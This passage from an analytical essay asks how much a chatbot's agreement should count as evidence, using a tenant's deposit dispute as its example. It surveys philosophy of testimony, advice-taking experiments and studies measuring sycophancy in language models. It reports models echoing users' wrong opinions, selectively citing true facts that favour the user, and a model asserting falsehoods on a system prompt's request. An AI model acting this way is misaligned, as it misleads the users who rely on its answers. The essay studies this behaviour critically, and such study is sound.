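Coady's argument gives the tenant little reason to treat her chatbot's agreement as evidence. The neighbour chose one forecaster over others, whereas an echoing chatbot agrees with whoever is typing. A chatbot might agree more readily with users who seem competent, for example because they quote the statute. But the tenant would learn little from that, because the chatbot judges her competence from her own message, and she already knows whether she has read the statute.

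### Followers who check

Jennifer Lackey's *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) goes further than Coady. As Barnett reports the argument, an opinion resting entirely on someone else's can still add support if the person relied on it autonomously. That means assessing how reliable the source is, watching for contrary evidence and comparing the claim with what one already believes. People who merely parrot a source do none of this. Lackey agrees that their opinions add nothing, but thinks this is because they are irrational and so aren't the equals, or "epistemic peers", of the person they copy. She therefore sees no need for a special rule about independence to dismiss their opinions.

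Barnett has two replies. First, a blind copier is exactly as accurate as the source. If peers are people who are equally likely to be right, the copier is a peer, so only dependence can explain why the copied opinion is worthless.

The other reply uses a deliberately unrealistic case about telling the sex of chickens. Dawn judges by head movements, and millions of others judge by the way a chicken struts. Each method is right 90 percent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies it. Dawn says that a chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. They are all rational and none has copied anyone, but a bystander should still think the two answers equally likely. Anyone who knew that the millions used the same method could have predicted that they would agree, so their opinions together are only as much evidence as one person's.

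Barnett concludes that dependence is a matter of predictability. One opinion depends completely on another if someone who knew the second could have been certain of the first in advance. This explains why Lackey's autonomous followers often add evidence. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answer and then double-checks it. If he would have caught half of her mistakes, his agreement is evidence that she made none. But if he never changes a copied answer, his agreement adds no evidence, however carefully he seems to check.

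Barnett's account seems to fit chatbots better. A chatbot's "yes" may follow several paragraphs that look like careful checking. Those paragraphs make the "yes" stronger evidence only if similar paragraphs sometimes end in "no", and do so more often when the user is wrong.

Agreement from an advisor who has heard your view can be strong evidence if the advisor catches enough wrong opinions. If a chatbot reads the tenant's guess, never disputes a correct opinion and catches a share *c* of wrong ones, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − *c*). If it catches half of wrong opinions, its "yes" justifies raising her confidence from 70 percent to 82. If it catches three quarters, the figure is 90 percent, the same as for the colleague who hasn't heard her guess and is right four times in five. If it catches nine tenths, the figure is 96 percent, so an advisor who has heard your view can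 provide stronger evidence than one who hasn't. Agreement from the Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested was as strong as agreement from a checker that catches 41 to 58 percent of wrong opinions.

Agreement is sometimes stronger evidence when two people are not fully independent. Barnett imagines two people who are each right five times in six but never wrong about the same question. They are not independent, since one person's mistake guarantees that the other is right, but whenever they agree, they are correct. Real pairs never fit this pattern exactly, but agreement between two people with different weak spots can still be more reliable than agreement between two independent people with the same accuracy.

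### An echoed verdict with new reasons

A chatbot's reply usually contains more than "yes". Because the chatbot was trained on far more text than the tenant has read, it may mention a statute she has never heard of. Her opinion may have prompted both the "yes" and the mention, but it had no influence on the statute's text. If she looks up the statute and finds that the limit is 30 days, she has new evidence that doesn't depend on the chatbot's word, even if the "yes" only echoed her opinion.

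This works only for reasons she can check. Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, which only experts can assess, from exoteric ones, which novices can assess too. If the chatbot says that local courts are strict about the deadline and she can't look up the cases, she only has a second claim from the same advisor, which may also be a product of her question.

How much a successful check establishes depends on what she checks. A valid proof settles the claim, because a false claim can't be validly proved from true premises. A calculation usually settles less. Suppose the tenant believes she is owed 975 euros of a 1,200-euro deposit, and the chatbot confirms this by subtracting 85 for cleaning and 140 for a broken door. She can redo the subtraction, and its correctness doesn't depend on what she hoped to hear. But it doesn't show that the landlord may charge her for the door. Even an accurate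 quotation can mislead her. The chatbot might quote the section of the law that gives landlords 30 days but omit another that gives them only 14 if they make no deductions.

### True reasons can be a biased sample

A chatbot that leans toward the tenant's view could quote the first of those sections and leave out the second. Everything it wrote would be true and would pass every check she made.

The problem is worse for questions that no single fact can settle. Suppose the tenant is 70 percent sure she would win in court against her landlord, and ten facts bear on the question. Each fact independently has a 60 percent chance of favouring her view if her view is right and a 40 percent chance if it is wrong. If she came across three of the facts at random and all favoured her view, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, and she could be 89 percent confident.

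Now suppose a chatbot goes through all ten facts and reports three that favour her view. It will find at least three 99 percent of the time if she is right and 83 percent of the time if she is wrong. The ratio is only 1.2, which justifies 73 percent confidence. She may have confirmed the same three facts in both cases, but how strongly they support her view depends on how they were selected.

A selected list is even less informative when the chatbot has read widely. If it has a hundred such facts to choose from, it can almost always find three in her favour, whether or not she is right, so the list should leave her confidence at 70 percent. The chatbot's knowledge gives her more reasons to check, but it also makes it easier to make a plausible case for a false belief.

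Human experts can produce slanted evidence without lying, too. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies could produce such a gap without a single false result, simply through their choice of which studies to fund and which to publish. (Some of the gap might also be innocent, if companies mostly fund research on their more promising drugs.)

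### What would the advisor have said if you were wrong?

In one of Barnett's cases, Beth thinks of an argument and Chad finds it convincing. To decide how strongly his agreement supports the argument, Barnett asks how likely Chad was to be persuaded if the argument was good, and how likely if it was bad. The fact that he was persuaded mustn't influence either answer. If Beth is so charismatic that she would have convinced him even with a bad argument, his agreement is little evidence that the argument is good.

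Everyone in the dispute should be able to accept this comparison. Goldman states it in symbols as a condition. Coady's good judge of forecasters would probably have ignored a bad forecaster, and Lackey's autonomous follower might have noticed that a false claim conflicted with other things she knew. On all three accounts, the tenant has reason to ask whether her chatbot would have said something different if she had been wrong. She can also ask whether it could have made an equally convincing case for 30 days if the limit were really 21.

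This means supposing that the law is different, whereas testing for an echo means supposing that somebody with the opposite opinion had asked about the same law. A chatbot that learned "30 days" from an out-of-date web page isn't echoing her, but it would still say 30 if the limit were now 21, so she can't use its agreement to check whether the law has changed. She can test for an echo in a minute by starting a new conversation and typing 14 instead of 30. To find out how the chatbot treats her mistakes, she needs questions that she got wrong and has since learned the answers to from another source.

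## How does the user's opinion get into the AI's answer?

A chatbot can echo the tenant's opinion only if she reveals it and the model then follows it. Psychologists have studied how often people reveal their views when asking for advice, and computer scientists have measured how language models respond to a view in the prompt.

### How often people reveal their view

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, studied how people ask others for a number, in everyday settings and in the laboratory, and found that they included their own estimate 20 to 50 percent of the time. The researchers call this estimate an anchor because it makes it harder for the advisor to judge independently. Larrick (2026), in *Including anchors when seeking advice*, puts the share at about a third.

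Five preregistered studies with 6,981 participants examined why people do this and how it affects them. People who wanted to make a good impression were more likely to include an anchor, and people trying not to influence their advisor were less likely to. Including one did help them make a good impression, but they gained less from averaging the advisor's estimate with their own because the two estimates shared some errors.

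Larrick points out that adding a second judgment to the first improves accuracy more than adding any later one. When the estimates are independent and equally good, averaging in a second removes half of the error variance, and a third removes only another sixth of the original. Someone who consults a single advisor and anchors them therefore compromises the opinion that would have helped most.

These studies concern requests to other people, and people may care less about looking competent to a chatbot. But people also reveal their views simply because those views are fresh in their minds. *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports two preregistered studies with 2,109 participants, in which people who had engaged more deeply with a decision before asking for advice were more likely to anchor their advisor by including their own conclusion in the question.

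This complicates the standard advice to think for yourself before you ask. Judge-advisor experiments require every participant to do so, but the experimenter makes sure the advisor never sees the judge's estimate. Nobody hides the tenant's estimate from the AI, and the more carefully she has thought about her deposit, the more likely she is to type "30 days" into the question.

### Questions that lean one way

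A question can reveal the user's opinion without stating it. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked 768 people about their beliefs on six topics, including the health effects of caffeine and the impact of nuclear energy. Each person then wrote a search term they would use to learn more, and someone who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. Depending on the topic, 9 to 34 percent of the terms leaned one way or the other. The lean tended to match the person's existing belief, though the correlations were weak, from 0.13 to 0.24.

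The correlation between belief and search term was stronger, at 0.34, when another 713 participants chose the subject themselves, each naming a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8 percent said they had worded the search to confirm what they already believed, and leaving them out barely changed the result. Most people who ask leaning questions apparently want to find something out. The tenant probably did too, since someone who only wanted to hear "yes" would have had little reason to ask.

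Leung and Urminsky then tested whether the wording of a search affects what people end up believing. They randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, the two groups' beliefs differed in the direction of their search terms, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. When 251 other people saw identical results under different search terms, their beliefs didn't differ, so the wording affected beliefs through the results it brought up.

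In another study, people searched for their chosen food or drink with a search engine that secretly replaced their query with one about either its benefits or its risks. Both groups rated the results about equally useful and relevant, but the "benefits" group ended up with a more favorable view of the food or drink. Neither group seems to have become wary of the one-sided results.

Chatbots produced a similar effect. Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people answers from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to questions that leaned one way or the other. The answers explicitly acknowledged the opposing view, but people who read answers to opposite questions still ended up about half a standard deviation apart in their views on gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy.

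Someone who asks about the benefits of caffeine should get a list of benefits, and the model can supply one without echoing or agreeing with the user's opinion. The answer resembles the one-sided selection of true facts described in the previous section, except that the user made the selection by asking only about benefits, usually without noticing.

### What people type into chatbots

Users often ask chatbots leading questions about medical treatment. For *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues took 11,000 health conversations from two large collections of chatbot logs and had a language model classify the users' 25,000 messages. About 23 percent of the messages that asked about treatment were leading questions, in which the user asked whether a particular drug would work for their condition rather than which drug would be best. About a third of the conversations in which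 users asked about treatment contained a leading question.

Leading questions often came after the user had asked about treatment. Users may have formed a view by then, which would fit what Reif and colleagues found about people who have thought harder. Or the chatbot may have named the drug in an earlier reply, in which case the user was repeating the chatbot's own suggestion.

Two clinicians checked 75 of the leading questions. One judged the proposed treatment inappropriate in 26 of them and the other in 28, but both rejected it in only 18 (24 percent). At least one clinician rejected the treatment in 48 percent of the questions, so many of these users needed an advisor who would disagree with them.

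These figures show only roughly how often users state opinions. A person who asks whether a drug will work may doubt it, although the model receives the drug's name either way. The logs are in English, and some are years old. Paruchuri and colleagues also suspect that people write more guardedly when they know their messages will go into a public dataset. Still, the figure of a quarter for treatment questions is close to what Reif and colleagues found among people asking other people.

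An opinion can also reach the model from an earlier conversation, because some chatbots remember what users have told them and draw on it later. After withdrawing its over-agreeable update in 2025, OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog). *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has since provided a benchmark for sycophancy that comes from an AI agent's memory. If the tenant complained last week that her landlord had only 30 days, she might get her own view back even if she asks a neutral question today.

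### Why models follow the opinion

Part of the explanation is the ratings that developers use in training. Sharma, Tong and colleagues, whose 2023 study of those ratings appears in the first section, also found that the five AI assistants they tested adopted users' views, gave way to users on factual questions and copied users' mistakes. Developers can release a version that behaves this way even after testing it, as OpenAI did with the update it later withdrew. According to the account Willison quotes, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

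*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate AI models, stresses that training on ratings can push a model towards or away from agreement, depending on which way the ratings lean. The results of Yang and colleagues showed that ratings can't explain the whole tendency to agree. Even without ratings, a model that predicts text can develop some tendency to follow an opinion, because in ordinary writing the words "I believe the right answer is B" make it more likely that B will come up again.

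*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested almost exactly those words on seven models of similar size, each from a different family. The models answered multiple-choice questions from a standard test that covers 57 academic subjects. Before each question, the researchers inserted a sentence in which the user claimed to believe one of the three wrong options, chosen at random. The models picked the user's wrong option 63.7 percent of the time on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 percent. That range includes OPT and Pythia, two plain text predictors that nobody had trained to please raters.

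Some of this agreement would have occurred without the user's opinion, but even a model guessing blindly would have picked the user's option only a quarter of the time. If all seven models had been guessing, an average agreement of 63.7 percent would still imply an echo rate of about 0.5 for false opinions. The implied rate is higher for models that do better than guessing.

Wang and colleagues gave the models only wrong opinions, so their results set only an upper limit on the likelihood ratio. At best, a model would agree with every correct opinion. If it also agreed with 63.7 percent of wrong ones, its agreement would have a ratio of 1/0.637, or about 1.6, and could raise the tenant's confidence from 70 percent to 79 at most. Agreement from the least resistant model could raise it to 71 percent at most.

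The researchers also had the user claim to be a beginner in some prompts and an expert, such as a professor of computer science, in others. The difference changed a model's rate of agreement by no more than 4.4 percentage points. An advisor who treated the user's opinion as evidence would give more weight to a professor's opinion than to a beginner's, at least within the professor's own subject. These models seem to have responded to the presence of an opinion without weighing how likely it was to be right.

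Changing the pronoun had a more consistent effect. All seven models agreed less often when the prompt contained "They believe" than when it contained "I believe".

### Where the opinion takes effect inside the model

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. A technique called the logit lens shows which answer the model would be most likely to give if it stopped after a given layer. Wang and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and compared prompts that contained a wrong opinion with prompts that contained none.

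In the first ten layers, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer had much of a lead. The results for the two sets of prompts diverged between about layers 16 and 19, where the correct answer pulled ahead if the prompt contained no opinion and the user's answer pulled ahead if it contained a wrong one. The researchers then replaced the model's internal values at the critical layers with values from a different version of the prompt. This reduced the model's agreement with the user, which shows that the changes at those layers help to cause it.

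When a prompt to Llama contained a wrong opinion, the correct answer never built up a strong lead at any layer, so the model was not working out the right answer and then withholding it. This result comes from a small model that had to reply with a single letter, and it may not carry over to larger models that write out their reasoning first. If it does, a user can't expect to recover the model's "real" opinion by telling it to be honest after it has answered.

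### When following an opinion is reasonable

A model that moves towards a user's opinion may be doing nothing wrong, because opinions are evidence. An advisor who knows nothing about tenancy law, but knows that people like the tenant are right 70 percent of the time, should be 70 percent confident in her view after hearing it. Researchers who count every change of answer as sycophancy will therefore mislabel some sensible changes.

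Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate sycophancy from treating the user's opinion as evidence. They asked models for probabilities on uncertain questions: how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether behaviour would be acceptable in a particular country. Each question came in three versions. The first contained no opinion, the second included a named person's belief in a certain outcome, and the third replaced that person with "I". They used the shift from the first version to the second to estimate how far the model treats an opinion as evidence, and counted any further shift in the third as sycophancy.

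The researchers measured the shifts in log odds. The table converts the average shifts into percentages for a model that would give the outcome a 50 percent chance if the prompt contained no opinion.

| Model | After a named person's opinion | After the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 66% |
| Phi-4 14B | 55% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
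| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |

The two small Llama models shifted their answers toward the user's opinion but not the named person's, which is hard to defend as a response to evidence. GPT-4o mini's answers shifted almost as much toward a stranger's opinion as toward the user's, so by this standard it was hardly sycophantic.

The comparison could understate sycophancy. As Atwell and colleagues acknowledge, a user who mentions only one person's opinion may seem to share it, so the middle column could include some sycophancy. The comparison could also overstate sycophancy, because a user often knows more about their own situation than a named stranger does, and a model might reasonably give the user's opinion more weight.

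Atwell and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent. They asked each model how likely an outcome was before and after some new evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome did or didn't occur. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate what the later probability should have been, given the model's other answers. When a user's opinion pushed a model's reaction further, the error generally grew if the model had already overreacted to the evidence and usually shrank if it had underreacted. In GPT-4o mini, for example, the typical error rose by about 10 percentage points in the first case and fell by about 10 in the second. Atwell and colleagues regard the improvement as an accident, because the opinion happened to offset a different fault.

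Whether a shift is rational or sycophantic matters much less to the tenant than to someone judging how well the model reasons. Her 70 percent confidence already reflects all the evidence behind her opinion. If the chatbot moves from 50 to 70 percent because it sensibly trusts her, its answer gives her no new evidence. If she let that answer raise her confidence, she would be counting her own evidence twice, even though the model had reasoned perfectly. To know how much of the model's answer came from her, she would need the total shift, which is the difference between the right-hand column and 50 percent.

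One of the BASIL experiments shows how much results can differ between the two standards. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B further on 600 of its own answers that best fitted Bayes' rule. Afterwards the user's opinion had only slightly more influence than a named person's, so most of the sycophancy had gone. But the model now followed the named person as well. In terms of the table, its estimate rose to 66 percent after a named person's opinion and 69 percent after the user's. Training had removed about nine tenths of the extra influence of the word "I", but only about a third of the user's total influence on the answer.

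### What tests of current models measure

The models in these two studies are small or have since been replaced, and developers have worked on the problem. Wizwand's leaderboard page *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists sycophancy scores of 14.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5 and 4 for the version that reasons before it answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the company's tests before the model's 2026 release, describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6.

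That judgment seems to conflict with the tests by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, in which Sonnet 5 readily gave way to users, but both can be true. Sonnet 5 may have improved on a predecessor that was even worse, or Anthropic's tests may have concentrated on flattery and bad plans while Shapira and colleagues asked about facts. The same system card reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. If a model is indiscriminately negative, its "no" is weaker evidence, so a developer could lower a model's sycophancy score without making its answers more informative.

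Anthropic's more recent *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a related weakness in Mythos 5.1, which was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert something false when a system prompt asked it to and the harm seemed low. The request in this case comes from whoever wrote the system prompt, usually a company that has built a product on the model. A model could follow such requests without deferring to users' opinions, or the reverse.

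Part of the difficulty is that researchers have never settled on one test for sycophancy. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) noted that there was no systematic method for evaluating it. Many methods now exist, but most produce a single rate. Yang and colleagues, for instance, focused on how often a model drops a correct answer for an incorrect one after the user objects. That rate is a sensible measure of harm, but it isn't enough to calculate a likelihood ratio.

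Some newer tests come closer. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends giving models opposite user opinions on questions with known answers, and scoring agreement separately from correctness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a benchmark that labels every claim a user makes as valid or not. Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, put 600 multiple-choice items to seven widely used assistants and measured what he calls correction selectivity, the ability to accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. The assistants varied widely, and a model willing to change its answer wasn't necessarily selective about when it did. A model that changes its answers unselectively is close to what Goldman called a non-discriminating reflector.

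### How a stated opinion weakens a "yes"

The study of Chinese models by Liu and colleagues, whose likelihood ratios appear in an earlier section, shows what happens to a model's agreement when the user adds an opinion. Take Doubao, ByteDance's model, answering without written reasoning. Asked a neutral question, it gave the correct answer 44.3 percent of the time, the incorrect answer 12.5 percent of the time, and otherwise said it was uncertain. When the user stated a correct opinion, Doubao agreed 52.7 percent of the time. When the user stated an incorrect one, it agreed 21.6 percent of the time. The likelihood ratios are

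$$\text{no opinion given: } \frac{44.3}{12.5} \approx 3.5 \qquad \text{opinion given: } \frac{52.7}{21.6} \approx 2.4$$

The opinion added about the same amount to both rates, 8.4 percentage points if it was right and 9.1 if it was wrong. But the first rate started at 44.3 percent, so it rose by about a fifth, while the second started at 12.5 percent and rose by nearly three quarters. A model's agreement therefore loses value even if true and false opinions sway it about equally, because a similar increase makes a much larger difference to an answer that would otherwise have been rare.

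Most of the extra agreement with wrong opinions came from questions on which Doubao would otherwise have been uncertain. Its share of correct answers fell by only 2.2 points, while its share of "uncertain" answers fell by 6.9. When the model reasoned before answering, its share of correct answers stayed at about 63 percent despite the wrong opinion, so a test that recorded only correct answers would not have detected an effect. But "uncertain" answers fell from 16.1 percent to 5.9, and incorrect answers rose by 10 points.

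Liu and colleagues also tracked how the answers to individual questions changed. When Doubao with reasoning was uncertain at first, it switched to the user's wrong answer on 39.8 percent of questions after the user stated it. For Qwen with reasoning, the figure was 56.1 percent. A few of these answers might have changed anyway if the question had been asked again. Written reasoning made this switch more common in all three models. It also made the models less likely to change from a correct answer to an uncertain one, so it seems to have made them more decisive, whether or not they had good grounds.

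In five of the six settings, a stated opinion, whether right or wrong, made "uncertain" answers less common. The exception was DeepSeek without reasoning, which answered "uncertain" slightly more often after either kind of opinion.

If the tenant had asked only how long a landlord has, her chatbot might have told her that it wasn't sure, or that the limit depends on where she lives. Either reply would have sent her to look up the law. Including her guess made a "yes" more likely.

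## Why do people grow more confident when advisors agree with them?

One "yes" raised the tenant's confidence by 20 points. More than a decade before ChatGPT, psychologists were studying how people react to advisors whose agreement means very little. The experiment closest to her situation used real people's opinions, which the researchers chose because they matched what each participant already thought.

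### Advisors chosen because they agree

In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) asked people to estimate the calories in measured portions of food, such as a cup of yogurt, and to rate their confidence in each estimate. Participants then saw three other people's estimates and could revise their own. Afterwards they rated their confidence again and could bet on the accuracy of their answer. Accurate answers earned a bonus, so participants had a reason to use the advice well.

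The three opinions came from a pool of 100 that people had given in an earlier study. The researchers drew them at random on half of the trials and took them from those nearest to the participant's own first estimate on the other half. According to the extracts in Overcoming Bias' *Echo Chamber Confidence*, participants saw a header each time that described the three opinions either as a random draw or as "selected from those closest to your own initial opinion".

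Only the selected opinions raised participants' confidence. Participants also bet more often after seeing selected opinions than random ones (58 percent against 42), but their final estimates were more accurate after the random ones. When Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2008) first presented the work at a conference, they called the result paradoxical because participants had known on every trial how the opinions were sampled.

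We would expect this difference in accuracy from averaging. Averaging four independent, equally good estimates halves the typical error, but adding three opinions that match the participant's own leaves the average unchanged. Participants seem to have reacted accordingly, since Schultze and colleagues report that they were much more likely to keep their first estimate after seeing selected opinions.

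The selected opinions deserved so little confidence because a pool of 100 contains three people who nearly agree with almost any guess. This is less obvious because the three were real people who had arrived at nearly the same number without knowing what the participant thought. Suppose that estimates of the calories in a bowl of rice follow a bell curve around the true figure, with a standard deviation of 100 calories. The table shows how far away the advice would typically be.

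| Error in the participant's first estimate | Distance to the third-closest of 100 opinions | Average distance to a random opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 calories | 4 calories | 80 calories |
| 100 calories | 6 calories | 117 calories |
| 200 calories | 28 calories | 202 calories |

Participants who were exactly right and participants who were 100 calories off would both have seen three opinions within a few calories of their own, a difference that people who estimate in round tens would hardly notice. The likelihood ratio of this agreement is therefore close to 1.

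A commenter on the Overcoming Bias post objected that the extracts don't make clear whether the opinions or the headers caused the effect. The opinions seem much more likely. Participants were more confident under the header that gave them a reason to discount what they saw, and taking that header seriously should have made them less confident than the numbers alone would have.

### Agreement among the advisors or agreement with oneself?

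Yaniv and colleagues concluded that people pay attention to whether opinions are consistent but neglect how they became so. But the three opinions selected for each participant were close to the participant's own estimate, and therefore also close to one another. Participants might have been reacting to either kind of agreement.

This matters for someone who consults a single chatbot, because one advisor can't form a consensus. If only consensus reassured people, an echo from one chatbot should have little effect on their confidence, and the calorie experiment would be a poor guide to the tenant's case.

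Wanzel, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *Disentangling the effects of advisor consensus and advice proximity*, separated the two effects by adding a third condition, in which the advisors agreed with one another but not with the participant. Someone who had guessed 300 calories might see 395, 400 and 405 instead of 295, 300 and 305. The results supported Yaniv and colleagues' finding that accuracy depends on whether the opinions are independent. They did not support their explanation for confidence, because confidence depended mostly on how close the advice was to the participant's first estimate. Wanzel and colleagues call this social validation.

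Later work suggests that consensus among the advisors also has an effect. *A consistency account of advice taking* (2020) reports three experiments that varied closeness and consensus separately. It argues that both matter because they affect how consistent all the available information is, including the person's own estimate. One simple measure of consistency is the standard deviation of the participant's estimate and the three advisors' estimates. For a participant who guessed 300 calories, it is about 4 if the advisors say 295, 300 and 305, 43 if they say 395, 400 and 405, and 67 if they say 200, 310 and 390. On this account, the first set should inspire the most confidence and the last set the least.

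With only one advisor, the two explanations make the same prediction, because the only measure of consistency between the person's estimate and the advisor's is the distance between them. If the advisor echoes the person's estimate, that distance is zero.

### Confidence can rise while the answer stays the same

Schultze and colleagues, whose experiment on air distances appears in the first section, ran six experiments with 344 people. Each answer came with advice from a single advisor, so agreement among advisors could not affect the results. In the first experiment, the students believed their advisor was picked at random. They pressed the space bar to stop a rapid run of numbers from 1 to 100, and the number shown was supposedly the advisor's accuracy rank in an earlier study. The program always assigned them the advisor ranked 7th, and the made-up advice differed from their own estimate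 by 5 to 75 percent.

Later experiments used other tasks, extended the distances to 150 percent, and sometimes described the advisor as ranked 78th or gave no rank. The researchers fitted a curve to the changes in confidence in each experiment. The table shows the average gain calculated from these curves for five of the experiments, on a seven-point scale.

| Task | People | Supposed advisor | Gain, advice 5% away | Gain, 40% away | Gain, 75% away |
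|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air distances | 27 | Ranked 7th | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Calories | 31 | Ranked 7th | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Air distances | 39 in both groups | Ranked 7th | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| | | Ranked 78th | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Historical dates | 45 | No rank given | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Calories | 98 | No rank given | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Dates have no natural zero, so their percentages refer to the typical deviation of estimates in a pretest. In the first experiment, gains were not statistically distinguishable from zero when the advice was more than about 35 to 40 percent away.

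In the third experiment, the closeness of the advice affected confidence more than the advisor's competence did. Confidence rose by about 0.24 points more in the group advised by the 7th-ranked advisor than in the group advised by the 78th. It rose by about 0.7 points more when the advice was 5 percent away than when it was 40 percent away. A near-match from someone supposedly in the bottom quarter reassured people more than a distant estimate from someone near the top. The fourth experiment, with 104 students, only partly supports this. Closeness again raised confidence when the advisor seemed competent, but the weaker advisor's advice had little effect at any distance.

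Judged only by changes in people's estimates, the closest advice had the least influence. In the combined data from all six experiments, the weight of advice was only about 0.15 when the advice was 5 percent away, and it peaked at about 0.3 when the advice was 64 percent away. The weight of close advice was low mainly because people so often left their estimate unchanged. Schultze and colleagues suggest that everyone has a range within which they regard two numbers as practically the same, so they take advice inside that range as confirmation and see nothing to correct.

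Other research also suggests that people often don't blend advice with their own opinions. *Confidence advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making* (2021) found that participants tended either to accept advice or to ignore it, which departs from Bayes' rule. An average weight of 0.3 can therefore include many cases in which people ignored the advice entirely, and some of those people may still have become more confident.

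*The Bad Thing About Good Advice* criticises the field for concentrating on people's best guesses and proposes measuring how advice changes the probabilities people assign to all possible answers. Someone might estimate an air distance at 1,000 kilometres and think the true figure could easily be anywhere from 700 to 1,300. After hearing an advisor say 1,000, they might keep the same estimate but narrow the range to between 900 and 1,100, and may then see no reason to look at a map.

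### Why people trust agreement

Social psychologists have long held that disagreeing with a group makes people tense and uncertain, while agreeing with it strengthens their confidence. Koriat (2018) traces the claim about agreement to Festinger's work in 1954. This describes the reaction without quite explaining it. One of the main theories of advice-taking is that people give other opinions too little weight because they know their own reasons but not the advisor's. Ache (2017), in *Returning advice taking to the wild*, points out that this theory also doesn't explain why advice should raise a person's confidence when it doesn't change their judgment.

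A better explanation may be that agreement is often a sensible way to judge an advisor when nobody tells you the right answers. If someone gets 70 percent of yes-or-no questions right, an independent advisor who is right 90 percent of the time will agree with them on 66 percent of questions, while one who flips a coin will agree on 50 percent. A person who trusts whoever agrees with them will therefore tend to trust more accurate advisors.

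People appear to judge advisors by agreement when they don't learn the correct answers. *Advice-taking in the Dates task* reports Pescetelli and Yeung's finding that participants who never learned the answers tended to prefer advisors who agreed with them over accurate ones, while those who did learn the answers tended to prefer the accurate advisors.

Judging advisors by how often they agree fails if the advisor knows what the person thinks. If a person is right on 70 percent of questions, an advisor who is always right will agree with them on 70 percent, while an echo will agree on all of them and so look like the better advisor. Chatbot users seldom learn the correct answers to their questions, so they are mostly in the same position as the participants who preferred agreement.

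Having an opinion of one's own can also make it harder to use other people's. In *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel had some participants estimate calories from other people's opinions alone, without being able to form their own view first. These participants were more accurate than those who could make their own estimate first. The second group had more information, but they held on to their own estimates and so made poorer use of other people's.

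Agreement can also make people stop asking. *Seeking advice* introduced experiments in which participants can look at as many other people's judgments as they like, and predicted that they would look at more when the first advice was far from their own view. Rebholz (2022) reports that this is the usual pattern, in which close advice tends to raise confidence without changing the judgment, and people then seek less advice. The tenant, too, stopped looking after her "yes". If she was wrong, the echo not only made her falsely certain but may also have kept her from finding the right answer herself.

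### How much confidence does close advice justify?

Gaining confidence from advice close to one's own estimate can be justified, but according to Schultze and colleagues, only if the two estimates are independent and neither person is strongly biased. Under those conditions, the gain can be quite large, even for someone who doesn't change their answer.

Suppose two people's errors are independent, follow a bell curve centred on zero and have the same variance σ². Neither person knows anything else about the answer. The advice lies a distance *d* from the judge's first estimate, and the judge gives it a weight of *w*. The judge should then expect the final estimate to have a squared error of

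$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - w\right)^2 d^2$$

The first term is the error variance of the midpoint between the two estimates, which is the best available answer. The second term is the error added when the judge's final answer differs from the midpoint. When the advisor gives exactly the judge's number, *d* is zero, so the second term disappears and the expected squared error halves, even though the judge hasn't changed their estimate.

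In practice people also don't know how hard a question is, and the distance between two independent estimates helps them judge this. Suppose a question is equally likely to be easy, with typical errors of 50 kilometres, or hard, with typical errors of 200. Two independent estimates are four times as likely to coincide if the question is easy, so a perfect match raises the chance that it is easy from 50 to 80 percent. The next table compares the typical error of a judge whose first estimate was 1,000 kilometres in two cases, one where the judge knows the question is hard and one where the judge doesn't know.

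| Advice | Final estimate | Typical error, known to be hard | Typical error, difficulty unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 km | 200 km | 146 km |
| Independent, 1,000 km | 1,000 km | 141 km | 71 km |
| Independent, 1,400 km | 1,200 km | 141 km | 141 km |
| Independent, 1,400 km | 1,120 km | 162 km | 162 km |
| Echo, 1,000 km | 1,000 km | 200 km | 146 km |

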